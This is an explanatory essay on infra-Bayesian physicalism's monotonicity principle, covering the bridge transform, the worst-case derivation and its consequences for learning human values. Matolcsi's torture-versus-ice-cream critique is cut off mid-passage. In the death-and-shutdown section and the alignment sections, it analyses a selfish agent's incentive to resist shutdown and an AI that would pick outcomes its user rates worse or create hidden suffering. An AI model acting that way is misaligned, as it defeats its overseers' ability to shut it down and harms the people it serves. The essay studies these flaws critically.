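# The monotonicity principle in infra-Bayesian physicalism

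## Background: agents that care about which computations run

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical theory of agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021. An IBP agent judges outcomes by which programs the physical universe runs and what those programs output. The original version of the theory has an odd consequence called the monotonicity principle. The agent can never regard running one more program as a change for the worse, even if that program amounts to a person in agony.

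Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent that could think of itself as part of the universe. The monotonicity constraint was an unintended consequence of their solution.

### The trouble with cartesian agents

In most mathematical models of an ideal agent, the agent is separate from its environment, and the two interact only through the agent's actions and observations. Such agents are called "cartesian". The best-known example is AIXI, an uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones.

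That preference for simplicity causes a problem. A physical theory may be very short, but it describes particles or quantum fields, not what one particular camera will record. A cartesian agent has to predict its camera, so its hypothesis must combine the laws of physics with a "bridge rule", a recipe for finding the agent inside the physical world and translating between fields and pixels. This recipe is long and complicated.

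Kosoy described the problem to Filan in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. Consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, and then the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes. A physicist would reject this hypothesis because "all the pixels of this camera are black" is very complicated to describe in terms of particles. For a cartesian agent, though, it is one of the simplest events, so the condition adds almost no complexity to the hypothesis and the agent has to take it seriously.

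A worse version of the problem arises because the real bridge rule takes so many bits to describe. A rival hypothesis, that the agent lives in a simulation whose makers write its observations somewhere easy to describe, can be simpler. If the rival is a hundred bits shorter, the agent gives it 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. Beings that exist only in the agent's hypotheses could then influence its behaviour through what they would do in that simulation. Kosoy granted that this sounds absurd, but found it more convincing the longer one thinks about it.

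A separate difficulty is that a cartesian agent computes its loss from its actions and observations, while people care about many things they never observe, such as the suffering of someone out of sight. The loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, which the agent tries to make small. Defining it on physical states instead would require another bridge rule to get from those states to people, because different hypotheses describe different kinds of physical state, such as quarks or strings, and neither description includes people.

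IBP handles both difficulties by moving everything into the realm of programs. The agent knows its own source code. It takes a hypothesis that describes the universe from nobody's point of view and works out whether the universe runs that code, and with which inputs; those inputs are what the agent should expect to see. The loss function, likewise, takes as its arguments which programs run and what they output. If a person's suffering is a computation, the agent can care about it whether or not any camera points that way. (Physicalist Superimitation, Kosoy's proposal for aligning an AI with its user, relies on this too.)

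Designing an agent this way requires a commitment to computationalism. The agent draws no distinction between a thing and a faithful simulation of it. It cannot prefer a quantum universe containing a simulated classical one to a classical universe containing a simulated quantum one, provided the same programs run in both. Kosoy acknowledged in the interview that some people will find this liberating and others will reject it.

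### Choosing by the worst case

The "infra-Bayesian" half of the name concerns belief. A Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution over its hypotheses, and the standard guarantees about its learning assume that one of those hypotheses is true. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains why an agent that is part of the world cannot rely on this assumption. The world contains the agent and much else, so an exact model of the world would have to be more complex than the agent.

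An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions rather than committing to one. It doesn't treat any of them as more likely than another, and it judges each course of action by the distribution under which that action does worst. Economists call this kind of uncertainty, to which no single probability applies, Knightian uncertainty.

Gelb illustrates the rule with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". Omega, an excellent predictor, picks one and offers a bet on it that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that the truth doesn't depend on the answer given, expects to gain five cents on average and accepts. But Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega picks one that Bob will get wrong. Bob therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (¼ × $1.10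 − ¾ × $1). Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, uses the set of all probability distributions that fit the even odds, including those in which Omega's choice depends on the answers. For any way of betting, some distribution in the set gives an average loss, while declining yields zero under all of them, so Ingrid declines. If Omega in fact chose questions at random, Ingrid would be giving up an average of five cents a round.

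It helps to imagine an adversary who looks at the agent's plan and then selects the worst distribution that the agent's beliefs allow. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, named this adversary Murphy. Murphy need not exist, and if nobody is working against the agent, it does better than its guaranteed minimum.

The sets that IBP uses are called ultracontributions, and their members are called contributions. A contribution is like a probability distribution except that its total mass may be less than one. An ultracontribution is closed and also convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. If it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one. As long as losses are never negative, these smaller contributions do not affect the worst case. IBP includes them so that its operations on beliefs work.

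### Programs, physics and the manifest set

An IBP agent has beliefs about two things. The first is the state of the physical universe, where "state" means an entire history. Φ denotes the set of such states and may differ between hypotheses. For example, it could be the set of possible histories of a cellular automaton or of a set of quantum fields.

An agent can also be uncertain about what programs output. A computational universe assigns an output to every program under consideration, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. Nearly all members of Γ contain mistakes, such as giving 42 as the output of a program that computes 7 × 9. An agent with limited computing power does not know in advance which member is correct, so it can be uncertain about arithmetic just as it can about the weather. Each member also assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt, which is harmless because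 no physical event could contradict them.

A hypothesis is a joint belief about computations and the physical world, expressed as an ultracontribution over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. The belief must be joint because the theory uses the link between physics and programs. For example, someone who types 7 × 9 into a working calculator may not know what number will appear, but does know that it will be the output of that computation.

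The manifset set, α, is the subset of Γ containing every computational universe that a given physical history does not rule out. If 7 × 9 equals 63 in every member of α, then the physical world determines the answer, and the computation is instantiated, meaning that the universe runs it. If 7 × 9 equals 16 in one member and 42 in another, then nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer. Nobody has worked it out in their head or on a calculator, and nobody has ever laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

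A smaller manifest set means more computations are running, because each running program rules out the computational universes that assign it the wrong output. Suppose two programs, P and Q, each output one bit, so Γ has four members. If neither runs, α is all of Γ. If only P runs, α has two members, and if both run, it has one. In an intermediate case, α contains only the universe where both outputs are 0 and the universe where both are 1, so physics determines that P and Q agree but not what either outputs.

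The loss function takes a pair (γ, α), where γ is the correct computational universe and α is the manifest set. Since the correct universe cannot be one that physics rules out, γ must belong to α. The symbol elΓ denotes the set of all such pairs.

### The bridge transform

Hypotheses, however, are about Γ and Φ and do not include manifest sets. The bridge transform, Br, adds these sets. It is based on a counterfactual test, in which the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

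Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent wondering whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent can answer this without a bridge rule by considering its own code with "red room" as input, which outputs a decision to raise the left or right hand. If the physical world under the hypothesis depends on which output the agent supposes, the code runs on that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room. If the physical world is the same either way, there is no reason to think the code runs on that input.

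Formally, the transform takes a hypothesis Ξ over Γ × Φ and returns an ultracontribution over triples (γ, α, φ), where φ is a physical state. A contribution ω belongs to Br(Ξ) exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is

$$\mathrm{supp}\,\omega \subseteq \mathrm{el}_\Gamma \times \Phi$$

which means that ω puts mass only on triples where γ belongs to α. The second is that for every function s from Γ to Γ,

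$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}_\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s\times \mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma\times\Phi})_*\,\omega \;\in\; \Xi$$

Read from right to left, the formula first uses s to rewrite the outputs of programs in any way, leaving the manifest set and the physical state unchanged. It then discards any mass that now lies on a computational universe outside its manifest set, and drops the manifest sets. The original hypothesis must already have allowed the result. In other words, if α contains several computational universes, it must be possible to swap one for another and still have a combination with physics that the hypothesis allows.

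In the calculator example, let Γ have two members, "63" and "42", and let the hypothesis allow either one as long as the screen, if it is on, shows the matching number. If the screen shows 63, the manifest set has to be {63}. Suppose it were {63, 42}. The test rewrites the output to 42, which is still in the manifest set, so the mass survives. The result is a world where 7 × 9 is 42 and a working calculator shows 63, which the hypothesis excludes. If the calculator is off, the same rewriting gives a world the hypothesis allows, so {63, 42} passes.

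The transform gives probabilities in cases between these extremes. For example, there might be one program that outputs 0 or 1, total ignorance about which, and a physical world with two possible outcomes, A and B.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability if the output is 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability if the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Overlap (the smaller of the two) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

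Any mass on the manifest set {0, 1}, the case where the program does not run, must still be allowed when it is rewritten to output 0 and when it is rewritten to output 1. This mass can therefore be at most 0.3 at outcome A and 0.3 at outcome B, for a total of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is the total variation distance between the two rows, which measures how far apart two distributions are by taking half the sum of their absolute differences (here, half of 0.4 + 0.4). Kosoy and Appel proved that, for one program with two outputs, the largest probability that the program does not run is always one minus this distance. The 0.6 is an upper bound, not an estimate, because the transform gives only a lower bound on the probability that the program runs.

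The example began with total ignorance about the output, and the theory needs ignorance of that kind. Suppose instead that the agent is an ordinary Bayesian whose single distribution gives each output probability ½, and that the program leaves no physical trace. Ideally, the theory would allow that the program is not running. But any member of the transform with total mass one has half its mass on output 0 and half on output 1. If any of the output-1 half had the manifest set {0, 1}, rewriting every output to 0 would push the mass on 0 above ½, which the single distribution does not permit. So the manifest set has to be {0} or {1} throughout, and the program counts as running. The same happens if the agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4. Members with total mass below one allow slight exceptions, but for Bayesian beliefs nearly every program counts as always running, which makes the notion of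 instantiation useless.

### Why the number of copies does not count

The definition does not depend on how many times the universe runs a program. Once one server has determined the program's output, every computational universe left in α agrees on it, so a second server doing the same work rules out no more of them.

Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking what a count of copies could mean. Two servers running the same AI in separate rooms look like two copies, and presumably they still are when placed side by side. But they could be replaced with a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or with one ordinary machine that has thicker wires. No obvious point in this series marks where two copies become one, and Kosoy concluded that "there's no such thing as number of copies". On this view, a program runs on a given input, or it doesn't, or the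 hypothesis gives some probability that it does.

If the universe runs the agent's code on both "red room" and "green room", those are two computations, and in that sense there are two copies of the agent with different experiences. An IBP agent can care about each copy, but it cannot give a thousand identical runs of the same hour, happy or miserable, more weight than a single run.

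## 2021: how the constraint arises and what it forbids

The bridge transform can establish that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. An agent that plans for the worst case must therefore assume that every harmful program may be running whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to prevent one. Kosoy and Appel (2021) derived this result in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* and then tried to make sense of it.

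### Any program might be running

The first step, Proposition 2.4, concerns the manifest set α, which shrinks as more programs run. Take any contribution that the transform allows and replace its manifest sets with smaller ones, leaving the correct computational universe γ and the physical state φ alone. As long as each smaller set still contains γ, the transform allows the new contribution too. In mathematical terms, Br(Ξ) is downward closed in the manifest set. (This is separate from the rule that an ultracontribution contains every contribution with less mass.)

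The proof needs only the transform's rewriting test. With a smaller manifest set, the test discards more of the rewritten mass and leaves a smaller contribution. A hypothesis that allows a contribution also allows every smaller one, so the contribution with the smaller set still passes the test.

For the calculator that is switched off, the transform allows both {63, 42} and, if the product is 63, the smaller set {63}, which means that something somewhere has worked out 7 × 9. α can keep shrinking in this way until it contains only γ, at which point every program under consideration is running. Ogren (2025) points out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that every belief the transform produces includes this possibility.

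Kosoy and Appel wanted this property, though it may look like a defect in the definition, because a hypothesis describes the world at some level of detail, and a closer look might reveal small features that depend on further computations. Kosoy told Filan that one can describe the world in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and that nothing guarantees the list ends there. Some structure beneath quantum fields might encode a great many suffering humans, and an IBP agent can't rule this out.

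Kosoy and Appel also wanted refinement, which means making a hypothesis more informative, to remove possibilities and never add them. There are two ways to refine a hypothesis. One is to narrow its set of contributions, and Proposition 2.9 covers this case:

$$\Xi_1 \subseteq \Xi_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Br}(\Xi_1) \subseteq \mathrm{Br}(\Xi_2)$$

The other is to describe physics in finer detail. Let t be the function that takes each detailed physical state to its coarse description. Proposition 2.10 then reads

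$$(\mathrm{id}\times t)_*\,\mathrm{Br}(\Xi) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{Br}\big((\mathrm{id}\times t)_*\,\Xi\big)$$

On the left, the agent uses the detailed hypothesis to work out which programs run, then forgets the detail. On the right, it forgets the detail before working out which programs run. The left side must not allow any possibility that the right side excludes.

The calculator shows why this requires downward closure. Suppose a coarse hypothesis covers only the screen, which is blank, while a finer one also covers the chip, which has stored the product. If the product is 63, the manifest set under the finer hypothesis has to be {63}. If the coarse hypothesis allowed only {63, 42}, an agent that opened the calculator would find something it had already ruled out. So the coarse hypothesis must also allow {63}. The argument works for any program, because a finer description could always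 include something that records the program's output.

A finer hypothesis can add detail without changing the conclusions about which programs run. This happens if it adds only the scratches on the calculator's case and their pattern has nothing to do with the product (Proposition 2.11).

### What the worst case does to a loss function

An agent with these beliefs may still have a loss function that counts some program as harmful. Proposition 3.1 shows why the dislike makes no difference to its choices. For any loss function L, define a second one by

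$$L_{\max}(\gamma,\alpha) = \max_{\gamma\,\in\,\beta\,\subseteq\,\alpha} L(\gamma,\beta)$$

L<sub>max</sub> is the largest loss over all subsets β of α that contain γ, which is the worst that could happen if the programs in question run and perhaps others do too. When beliefs are downward closed, L and L<sub>max</sub> give the same worst-case expected loss.

This is because Murphy can start with the contribution that is worst under L<sub>max</sub> and move any mass on a pair (γ, α) to the pair (γ, β) where L reaches its maximum. Downward closure allows the resulting contribution, and its expected loss under L equals the original's under L<sub>max</sub>. Murphy can't do better, since L never exceeds L<sub>max</sub>.

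Suppose program P is harmful and adds 10 to the loss if it runs, while program Q is mildly good and adds 1 to the loss if it does not run. For simplicity, this example leaves out partly realized computations, such as the case where physics determines that the two outputs agree but not what they are.

| Programs that must run | True loss | Worst case allowed | Effective loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
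| Neither | 1 | P only | 11 |
| P only | 11 | P only | 11 |
| Q only | 0 | Both | 10 |
| Both | 10 | Both | 10 |

The agent now has a button that starts both programs. If it doesn't press the button, the true loss is 1 as long as neither program is running anyway. But the agent can't rule out the worst case, in which P is running and Q isn't, for a loss of 11. If it presses the button, both programs are certain to run and the loss is 10. It therefore presses the button, accepting a harm of 10 for a gain of 1.

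Making P worse doesn't change the agent's choice. If P added a million to the loss, the agent would compare 1,000,001 with 1,000,000 and still press. The harm appears in every row of the effective losses, so it cancels out of every comparison. For the same reason, the agent would rate a second button that starts only Q no higher than the first, and any small additional benefit from running P would make it prefer to run P.

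Since an agent with loss L behaves exactly like one with L<sub>max</sub>, Kosoy and Appel require loss functions to have the form of L<sub>max</sub> from the start. Under this requirement, called the monotonicity principle, the loss for a fixed γ must never rise when α shrinks.

The principle allows an agent to be indifferent to a program or to like it. The agent can also care about what programs output, because the principle only compares cases with the same γ. Kosoy said in a reply to a reader of the 2021 post, though, that this dependence on outputs doesn't seem to make much difference.

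Worst-case reasoning alone does not produce the principle. In a comment on *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a critical essay from 2023, Kosoy pointed out that the agent's uncertainty must also allow for anything to be running somewhere. If some hypothesis could guarantee that P was not running, Murphy could not choose a world where it was, and the agent in the example would not press the button.

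### Death, copies and shutdown

The consequences are easiest to see for a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences. Kosoy's example is an agent with no memory that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Its code may run on either input, on both or on neither. Under the principle, no outcome can be worse than "neither" or better than "both". The agent may prefer green to red, or red to green, but it can't prefer seeing only green to having one copy see green and another see red.

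For an agent with a longer life, death means that its code stops running. Any continuation of its life would involve more computation than death does, so with γ fixed, death must be at least as bad as every continuation, including the most painful one. An additional copy of the agent is also additional computation, so creating one can never make things worse, however miserable that copy is. (A copy here has its own experiences, since IBP doesn't count identical runs separately.)

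Kosoy and Appel also had to say how an ordinary loss function over lives becomes one over computations. Their Definition 3.1 is

$$L_{\mathrm{phys}}(\gamma,\alpha) = \min_{ha\,\in\,X^{\gamma\alpha}} \;\; \max_{d\,\sqsupseteq\,ha} L(d)$$

Here X<sup>γα</sup> is the set of histories that the agent actually experiences, each ending in an action, and d is a complete life up to a fixed time limit. For each history, the formula finds the highest loss among the complete lives that extend it. It then takes the lowest of these losses, so the best-off copy determines the loss for the whole agent.

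For example, let a full life last two days, each with a loss from 0 to 5. One copy has a loss of 0 on the first day and then dies. The formula assigns it the maximum loss of 5 for the second day, for a total of 5. Another copy has a loss of 3 on the first day and 0 on the second, for a total of 3. The agent's loss is therefore 3. Adding a third copy with a loss of 5 on each day, for a total of 10, leaves the agent's loss at 3. If there is only one copy and it lives to the time limit, the formula gives the ordinary loss of that life.

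Kosoy and Appel called this definition "somewhat arbitrary" but said that the monotonicity principle is not. The principle allows copies other than the best-off one to matter. Kosoy told the same reader that a sum over programs would also work, but that the minimum seemed less extreme. With a sum, the agent could give each experience some positive value and count every new copy as an improvement, whereas under Definition 3.1 a worse-off copy makes no difference. Ogren later wrote that the monotonicity requirement had limited the original theory to agents concerned only with their best-off copy, but that is too strong because the theory could use a sum instead.

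The principle rules out any formula under which adding a copy could raise the loss, such as an average over copies. If the only copy has a loss of 3 and a second is added with a loss of 10, the average rises to 6.5.

Kosoy and Appel remarked that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. If shutdown would end the agent's last running copy, the agent considers it as bad as the worst life it could have had from that point on. An agent whose loss doesn't depend on its own code has no such direct reason to resist, because its shutdown matters to it only through the effects on other things.

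Unselfish agents face a similar constraint. The 2021 post applies the same recipe to an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules, and gliders are small patterns that move across it. The formula is applied to each finite piece of the grid's history that the universe computes. It fills in the rest of the history in the worst way for the agent, then takes the best result among the pieces. Kosoy and Appel suggested treating diamonds similarly. They thought human preferences were not substantially different, since a "theory of people" could replace the rules of the grid.

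For such agents, destroying everything that matters corresponds to death, and duplicating the important part of the world corresponds to making a copy. Destroying everything that matters is therefore always the worst outcome, and creating a separate world that has no contact with this one is never a net harm, even if everyone in it is in agony.

### The four responses of 2021

Kosoy and Appel found this constraint odd because it seems coherent to have preferences that violate it. Humans arguably have such preferences, since they can imagine worlds they would call net negative. The 2021 post lists four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

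The possibility they thought most plausible is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors did not need to be, and it took people many centuries to stop regarding human minds as metaphysically special. If this is right, we still need a theory of cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe. Such an agent might supplement its physical hypotheses with a "theory of epiphenomena" that predicts, for example, which of several copies "I" will turn out to be.

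This would explain how someone can prefer death to torture, because a cartesian agent can rank some lives below an early death. It is less clear that the idea explains concern for others. Someone may think it would be wrong to create a distant world full of misery, even though they will never observe it. A purely cartesian agent can't express that judgement either, because its loss depends only on what it observes and does. The missing theory would need to combine cartesian freedom about what counts as bad with physicalist concern for unobserved events, and in 2021 it was only a suggestion.

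Alternatively, the formalism may be flawed. Kosoy and Appel mentioned a "cheap" escape: keeping only the maximal points of the bridge transform (and their mixtures). These are the contributions whose manifest sets are as large as the hypothesis permits, so a program doesn't run unless something requires it to. In the button example, the agent could then be sure that neither program would run if it did nothing. It would compare a loss of 1 with a loss of 10 and not press the button.

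The drawback is that refinement no longer behaves as Propositions 2.9 and 2.10 require. Ogren gives a small counterexample to the first. Suppose there are two computational universes, 1 and 2, and only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about which universe is correct keeps only the manifest set {1, 2}, so it concludes that physics has no connection with the computation. If the hypothesis is narrowed so that universe 1 is certainly correct, only {1} passes the transform's test, so the computation is definitely running. The agent has learned more and arrived at a possibility it had previously ruled out.

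The calculator example is a problem for Proposition 2.10. An agent that keeps only maximal points and knows about the blank screen concludes that nothing has computed 7 × 9, but opening the case can show that this is wrong. This might interfere with learning, because an infra-Bayesian agent relies on each true hypothesis for an upper limit on its expected loss. A coarse hypothesis that leaves out the machinery that runs P can be true as far as it goes and still give a limit of 1 when the actual loss is 11.

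Kosoy and Appel expected the easy way around the constraint to spoil the agent's ability to learn "in some way", but they had not proved it. In the 2023 comment, Kosoy still called the importance of refinement for learning a conjecture, and said it was unknown whether the properties in question were necessary. The argument against this workaround was therefore weaker than the proof of the principle, and the later repair does start from the maximal points.

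Another approach keeps the mathematics but reinterprets the preferences. The agent has never died before, so it has no experience of what follows death. Unless its prior is dogmatic, it gives some probability to hypotheses in which apparent death is not the end. These hypotheses make the expected outcome of dying better than the worst case. Suppose true death has a loss of 10, and the agent gives a probability of 20% to an afterlife with a loss of 0. The expected loss from dying is then 8, so the agent will choose to die rather than live a life with a loss of 9. The agent's apparent preference for death over suffering would then come from a prior biased against believing in death.

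This reproduces the behaviour, but it wrongly makes the preference depend on doubt about whether death is final. Many people who are convinced that death is final would still choose it over prolonged agony, and they don't seem to be secretly counting on an afterlife. Kosoy and Appel wrote that similar reasoning applies to unselfish agents, because the destruction of everything might turn out to be incomplete. That reasoning is harder to apply to the separate world full of misery, because declining to create that world destroys nothing, so there is no apparent death for the agent to be uncertain about.

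The least plausible option on the list is to accept the consequences and endorse them as a guide to action. This is consistent, but the derivation gives it little support. The principle comes from a rule for acting under uncertainty and a limit on what the agent can know, and neither implies that agony is harmless. An agent could hate P and still press the button, because it can never be sure that P isn't already running. But pressing the button makes P certain rather than merely possible, and most people would think that matters.

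Kosoy and Appel chose none of the four. They proposed to keep studying agents that obey the principle, hoping to find a natural extension of the theory that also admits other agents. If they found none, the work would at least clarify which properties a replacement theory should have.

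## 2021 to 2023: the problem for an AI that learns human values

For an AI to act on human values, someone has to give it those values in a mathematical form. IBP's form is attractive because its loss functions refer only to running programs, so an AI could adopt its user's loss function even though it sees and does different things. But if the user thinks that some lives are worse than no life at all, the monotonicity principle makes the AI get those values wrong. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel called the principle the most objectionable feature of their theory. Their default conclusion was that alignment would need a more general version, but they also asked how much damage the principle would do if they kept it.

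### The 2021 estimate

The toy user has preferences about the whole history of a cellular automaton like the Game of Life. The AI learns these preferences but acts on the monotone version of them, using Kosoy and Appel's recipe for gliders. They argued that the result would be close to optimal for the user in all probable scenarios, but found two kinds of case where it might not be.

One case is a choice between destroying everything and letting something worse happen. Suppose the user rates worlds from 0 (ideal) to 10 (as bad as possible) and gives an empty world a 5. The AI gives the empty world a 10, because a monotone agent can't rate any world as worse than an empty one. If the only alternative is a world that the user rates at 9, the AI brings about that world, though the user would have preferred the empty one. Kosoy and Appel replied that if these are the only options left, something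 has probably gone terribly wrong already.

This reply leaves out the risks an AI takes while things are still going well. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of destroying everything, another has a 0.9% chance of producing the world rated 9, and both otherwise lead to an ideal world. The user's expected loss is 0.05 for the first plan and 0.081 for the second, so the user prefers the first. The AI's expected losses are 0.1 and 0.081, so it chooses the second, which risks the world the user considers worse. An AI could face trade-offs like this long before any catastrophe.

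In the other kind of error, the AI might create several worlds that have no contact with each other, at least one good and some bad. Only the best world counts, so the AI would not be penalized for the bad ones. Kosoy and Appel thought an AI would usually have no incentive to do this, but in a footnote they made an exception for an AI looking for a compromise between several users.

Suppose Alice and Bob could share a world that each of them rates at 2, where lower is better. The AI could instead build one world that is ideal for Alice and another that is ideal for Bob, and score the outcome as 0 for both. But Alice's world may contain things that Bob considers atrocities, and the AI would ignore them because it bases Bob's score only on Bob's world. According to the footnote, this outcome could be much worse than the AI thinks. This exception is more serious than its place in a footnote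 suggests, since a powerful AI would presumably have to serve more than one person.

Kosoy and Appel added that the problem might be milder for methods that don't require the AI to learn a loss function, such as those based on imitating people. They concluded that the principle might not cause egregious misalignment in practice, but warned that they could easily have missed some failure modes.

### Physicalist Superimitation

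The question became more pressing once Kosoy had an alignment proposal that depended on IBP. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which surveys a research programme aiming at a general mathematical theory of agents, describes this proposal, Physicalist Superimitation (PSI, previously PreDCA). For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI works out which programs are running and which of those are agents. A program counts as an agent to the extent that some goal and some set of prior beliefs explain its behaviour without being contrived. The AI then looks for its user, who might be the agent that reads the AI's screen while the AI watches through a camera, since no other agent has such a short causal loop with it early on. It discards hypotheses that contain no user or more than one. In the rest, it infers the user's utility function from what the user was like before the AI began to influence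 them, so that it gains nothing by changing them. Finally, it picks the policy with the highest expected utility, using the inferred values of whoever is the user under each hypothesis. The proposal was still informal in 2023.

The survey covers monotonicity only briefly and does not include it among the five key problems it opens with. Kosoy mentions it under the last of eighteen numbered research directions, calling it a "bizarre constraint on values" for which there are only "wildly speculative explanations at present". It comes up again in a discussion of whether PSI would give an AI the right values.

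This placement makes the problem look smaller than Kosoy thought. The five key problems are all gaps in AIXI or in our understanding of agents like it, whereas monotonicity is a drawback of IBP, which Kosoy offers as an answer to two of those problems. In a retrospective review about a year after *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* came out, Kosoy had already called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism. A later review, written after Kosoy had proposed a solution, called it "by far the biggest issue with the framework".

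The difficulty for PSI is deciding what kind of agent a human is. Kosoy considered three answers, each of which has its own design for the AI.

If humans are physicalist agents, PSI should model them as such, and the AI should be an IBP agent too. Someone would then have to explain how the monotonicity principle could hold for human values in "reflective equilibrium", the values people would settle on after thinking everything through. Kosoy could imagine ways it might hold, but all of them required "biting bullets". The alternative was to remove the principle by extending or overhauling IBP.

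A commenter on Kosoy's retrospective review attempted such an explanation, based on evolution. Our ancestors sometimes faced situations that could cut their chances of reproducing to almost nothing, and they needed very strong motives to avoid them. Evolution therefore gave people something like a subagent obsessed with escaping intense suffering. This usually kept them alive. In extreme cases it could make them want to die, but they were unlikely to reproduce in those cases anyway, so the side effect had little effect on reproduction. On this account, preferring death to suffering is a by-product of a crude mechanism and probably wouldn't survive full reflection. The commenter argued that if evolution could build brains with unlimited computing power, it would never produce an agent that preferred not to exist, but admitted that the explanation was "pretty handwave-y".

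Even if this evolutionary account is right, it doesn't show that the preference is a mistake. Evolution would also have selected against choosing to remain childless, yet many people who make that choice endorse it on reflection. The account also doesn't explain why people object to a distant world full of misery, since that objection has nothing to do with escaping their own pain.

Another answer is that humans are cartesian agents but the AI should still be an IBP agent. PSI would then have to translate the user's values into a physicalist loss function, using recipes like those from 2021. Kosoy acknowledged that the result would not be truly aligned, because the AI would ignore any objection the user had to running certain computations. The survey suggests that "maa...aaybe" the difference is not significant, since PSI has no strong incentive to run those computations. This repeats the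 2021 estimate and has the same weaknesses.

The mismatch could also affect what the AI believes. Kosoy conjectured that two IBP agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, should end up with similar beliefs. She hoped to prove this in order to show that PSI would share its user's beliefs about the world. Cartesian agents can end up with different beliefs even under these conditions. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, simulators have more reason to fake Alice's experiences, so a cartesian Alice will take the idea of living in a simulation more seriously than a cartesian Bob will. An IBP agent with a cartesian user might therefore disagree with the user about which world they are in, as well as about what counts as harm.

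### An AI that gives its user a special place

The remaining answer keeps the user cartesian and makes the AI "transcartesian", meaning that it gives the user the special place in the universe that an ordinary cartesian agent gives itself. The survey describes this idea as very early-stage, but Kosoy has sketched how to formalize it by adding to IBP.

To the physical states Φ and the joint belief Ξ of an ordinary IBP hypothesis, a transcartesian hypothesis adds a map

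$$\tau:\Phi\to(A_0\times O_0)^{\leq\omega}$$

Here A₀ is the set of actions the user can take, and O₀ is the set of observations the user can make. The expression on the right is the set of all finite or infinite sequences of actions and observations. The function τ maps a complete physical history of the universe to the history of the user's life.

On its own, this would let a hypothesis label any physical pattern as the user's life. Kosoy therefore requires Ξ to put mass only on pairs (γ, φ) that satisfy

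$$ha\sqsubseteq\tau(\varphi)\;\Rightarrow\;a=G_0^{\gamma}(h)$$

G₀ is the user's source code, and the right-hand side is what that code outputs for the history h in the computational universe γ. The condition requires that if the user's life, according to τ, contains h followed by the action a, then a is the code's output on h. For example, if the code responds to a red room by raising the left hand, then τ cannot pick out a life in which the user sees a red room and raises the right hand.

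The loss function now takes the user's history as its argument:

$$L:(A_0\times O_0)^{\leq\omega}\to\mathbb{R}$$

The user's loss function doesn't have to be monotone. Murphy can still suppose that any program is running somewhere, which shrinks the manifest set α. But τ determines the user's life from the physical state φ, and shrinking α doesn't change φ, so the extra programs don't affect the loss. The user can assign a loss of 5 to an early death and 9 to a long life of agony, and the AI will respect this ranking.

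Events the user never observes are harder to cover. Kosoy also allows a hybrid loss that depends on both the user's history and the running programs, but it has to be monotone in the programs, so even this loss could not count secret torture by the AI as a harm if it didn't change the user's life. Kosoy mentions that the construction extends to users with "hidden rewards", whose values depend on states they don't observe. That might solve the problem, but the sketch doesn't work it out.

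Another drawback is that τ is a bridge rule, and its complexity counts against ordinary physics. Like a cartesian agent, the AI may therefore come to believe a simulation hypothesis that has a shorter rule. Kosoy does not regard this as an alignment problem, since a cartesian user would find the same hypothesis just as compelling. This fits the survey's definition of alignment, under which an AI should maximize the user's utility according to the user's own beliefs.

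The defence depends on how people reason. Few people conclude that they are almost certainly in a simulation because that would make their experiences simpler to specify. If the user isn't the kind of Cartesian agent that the model assumes, the AI could adopt a belief the user would reject. If the user is such an agent, the AI shares the user's belief, but that belief may be false, and the imagined simulators could manipulate both the user and the AI.

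### Torture and ice cream

On 26 April 2023, a week after Kosoy's survey appeared, David Matolcsi published the critical essay that prompted Kosoy's comment about learning and refinement. Matolcsi argued that infra-Bayesianism leads to the monotonicity principle under reasonable extra assumptions, and that the principle is not specific to IBP.

In Matolcsi's example, an agent can create a new person and torture them for a hundred years, in return for which a child gets an ice cream. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about everything it knows nothing about, such as the insides of quarks. It therefore assumes that quarks contain a vast number of copies of this person undergoing the same torture, and no copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good. Under this assumption, the torture adds one more instance to the huge number that already exist, while the child's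 enjoyment of the ice cream would be the first instance.

Whether the extra instance matters depends on how harm adds up. Matolcsi assumes that the badness of torturing N perfect clones in exactly the same way grows more slowly than N. It might stop growing after the first clone, as in IBP, or grow with the logarithm or square root of N. If it grows with the square root and there are already 10²⁰ hidden copies, torturing one more person adds only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ times the harm of the first torture. The ice cream outweighs that, so the agent accepts the deal.

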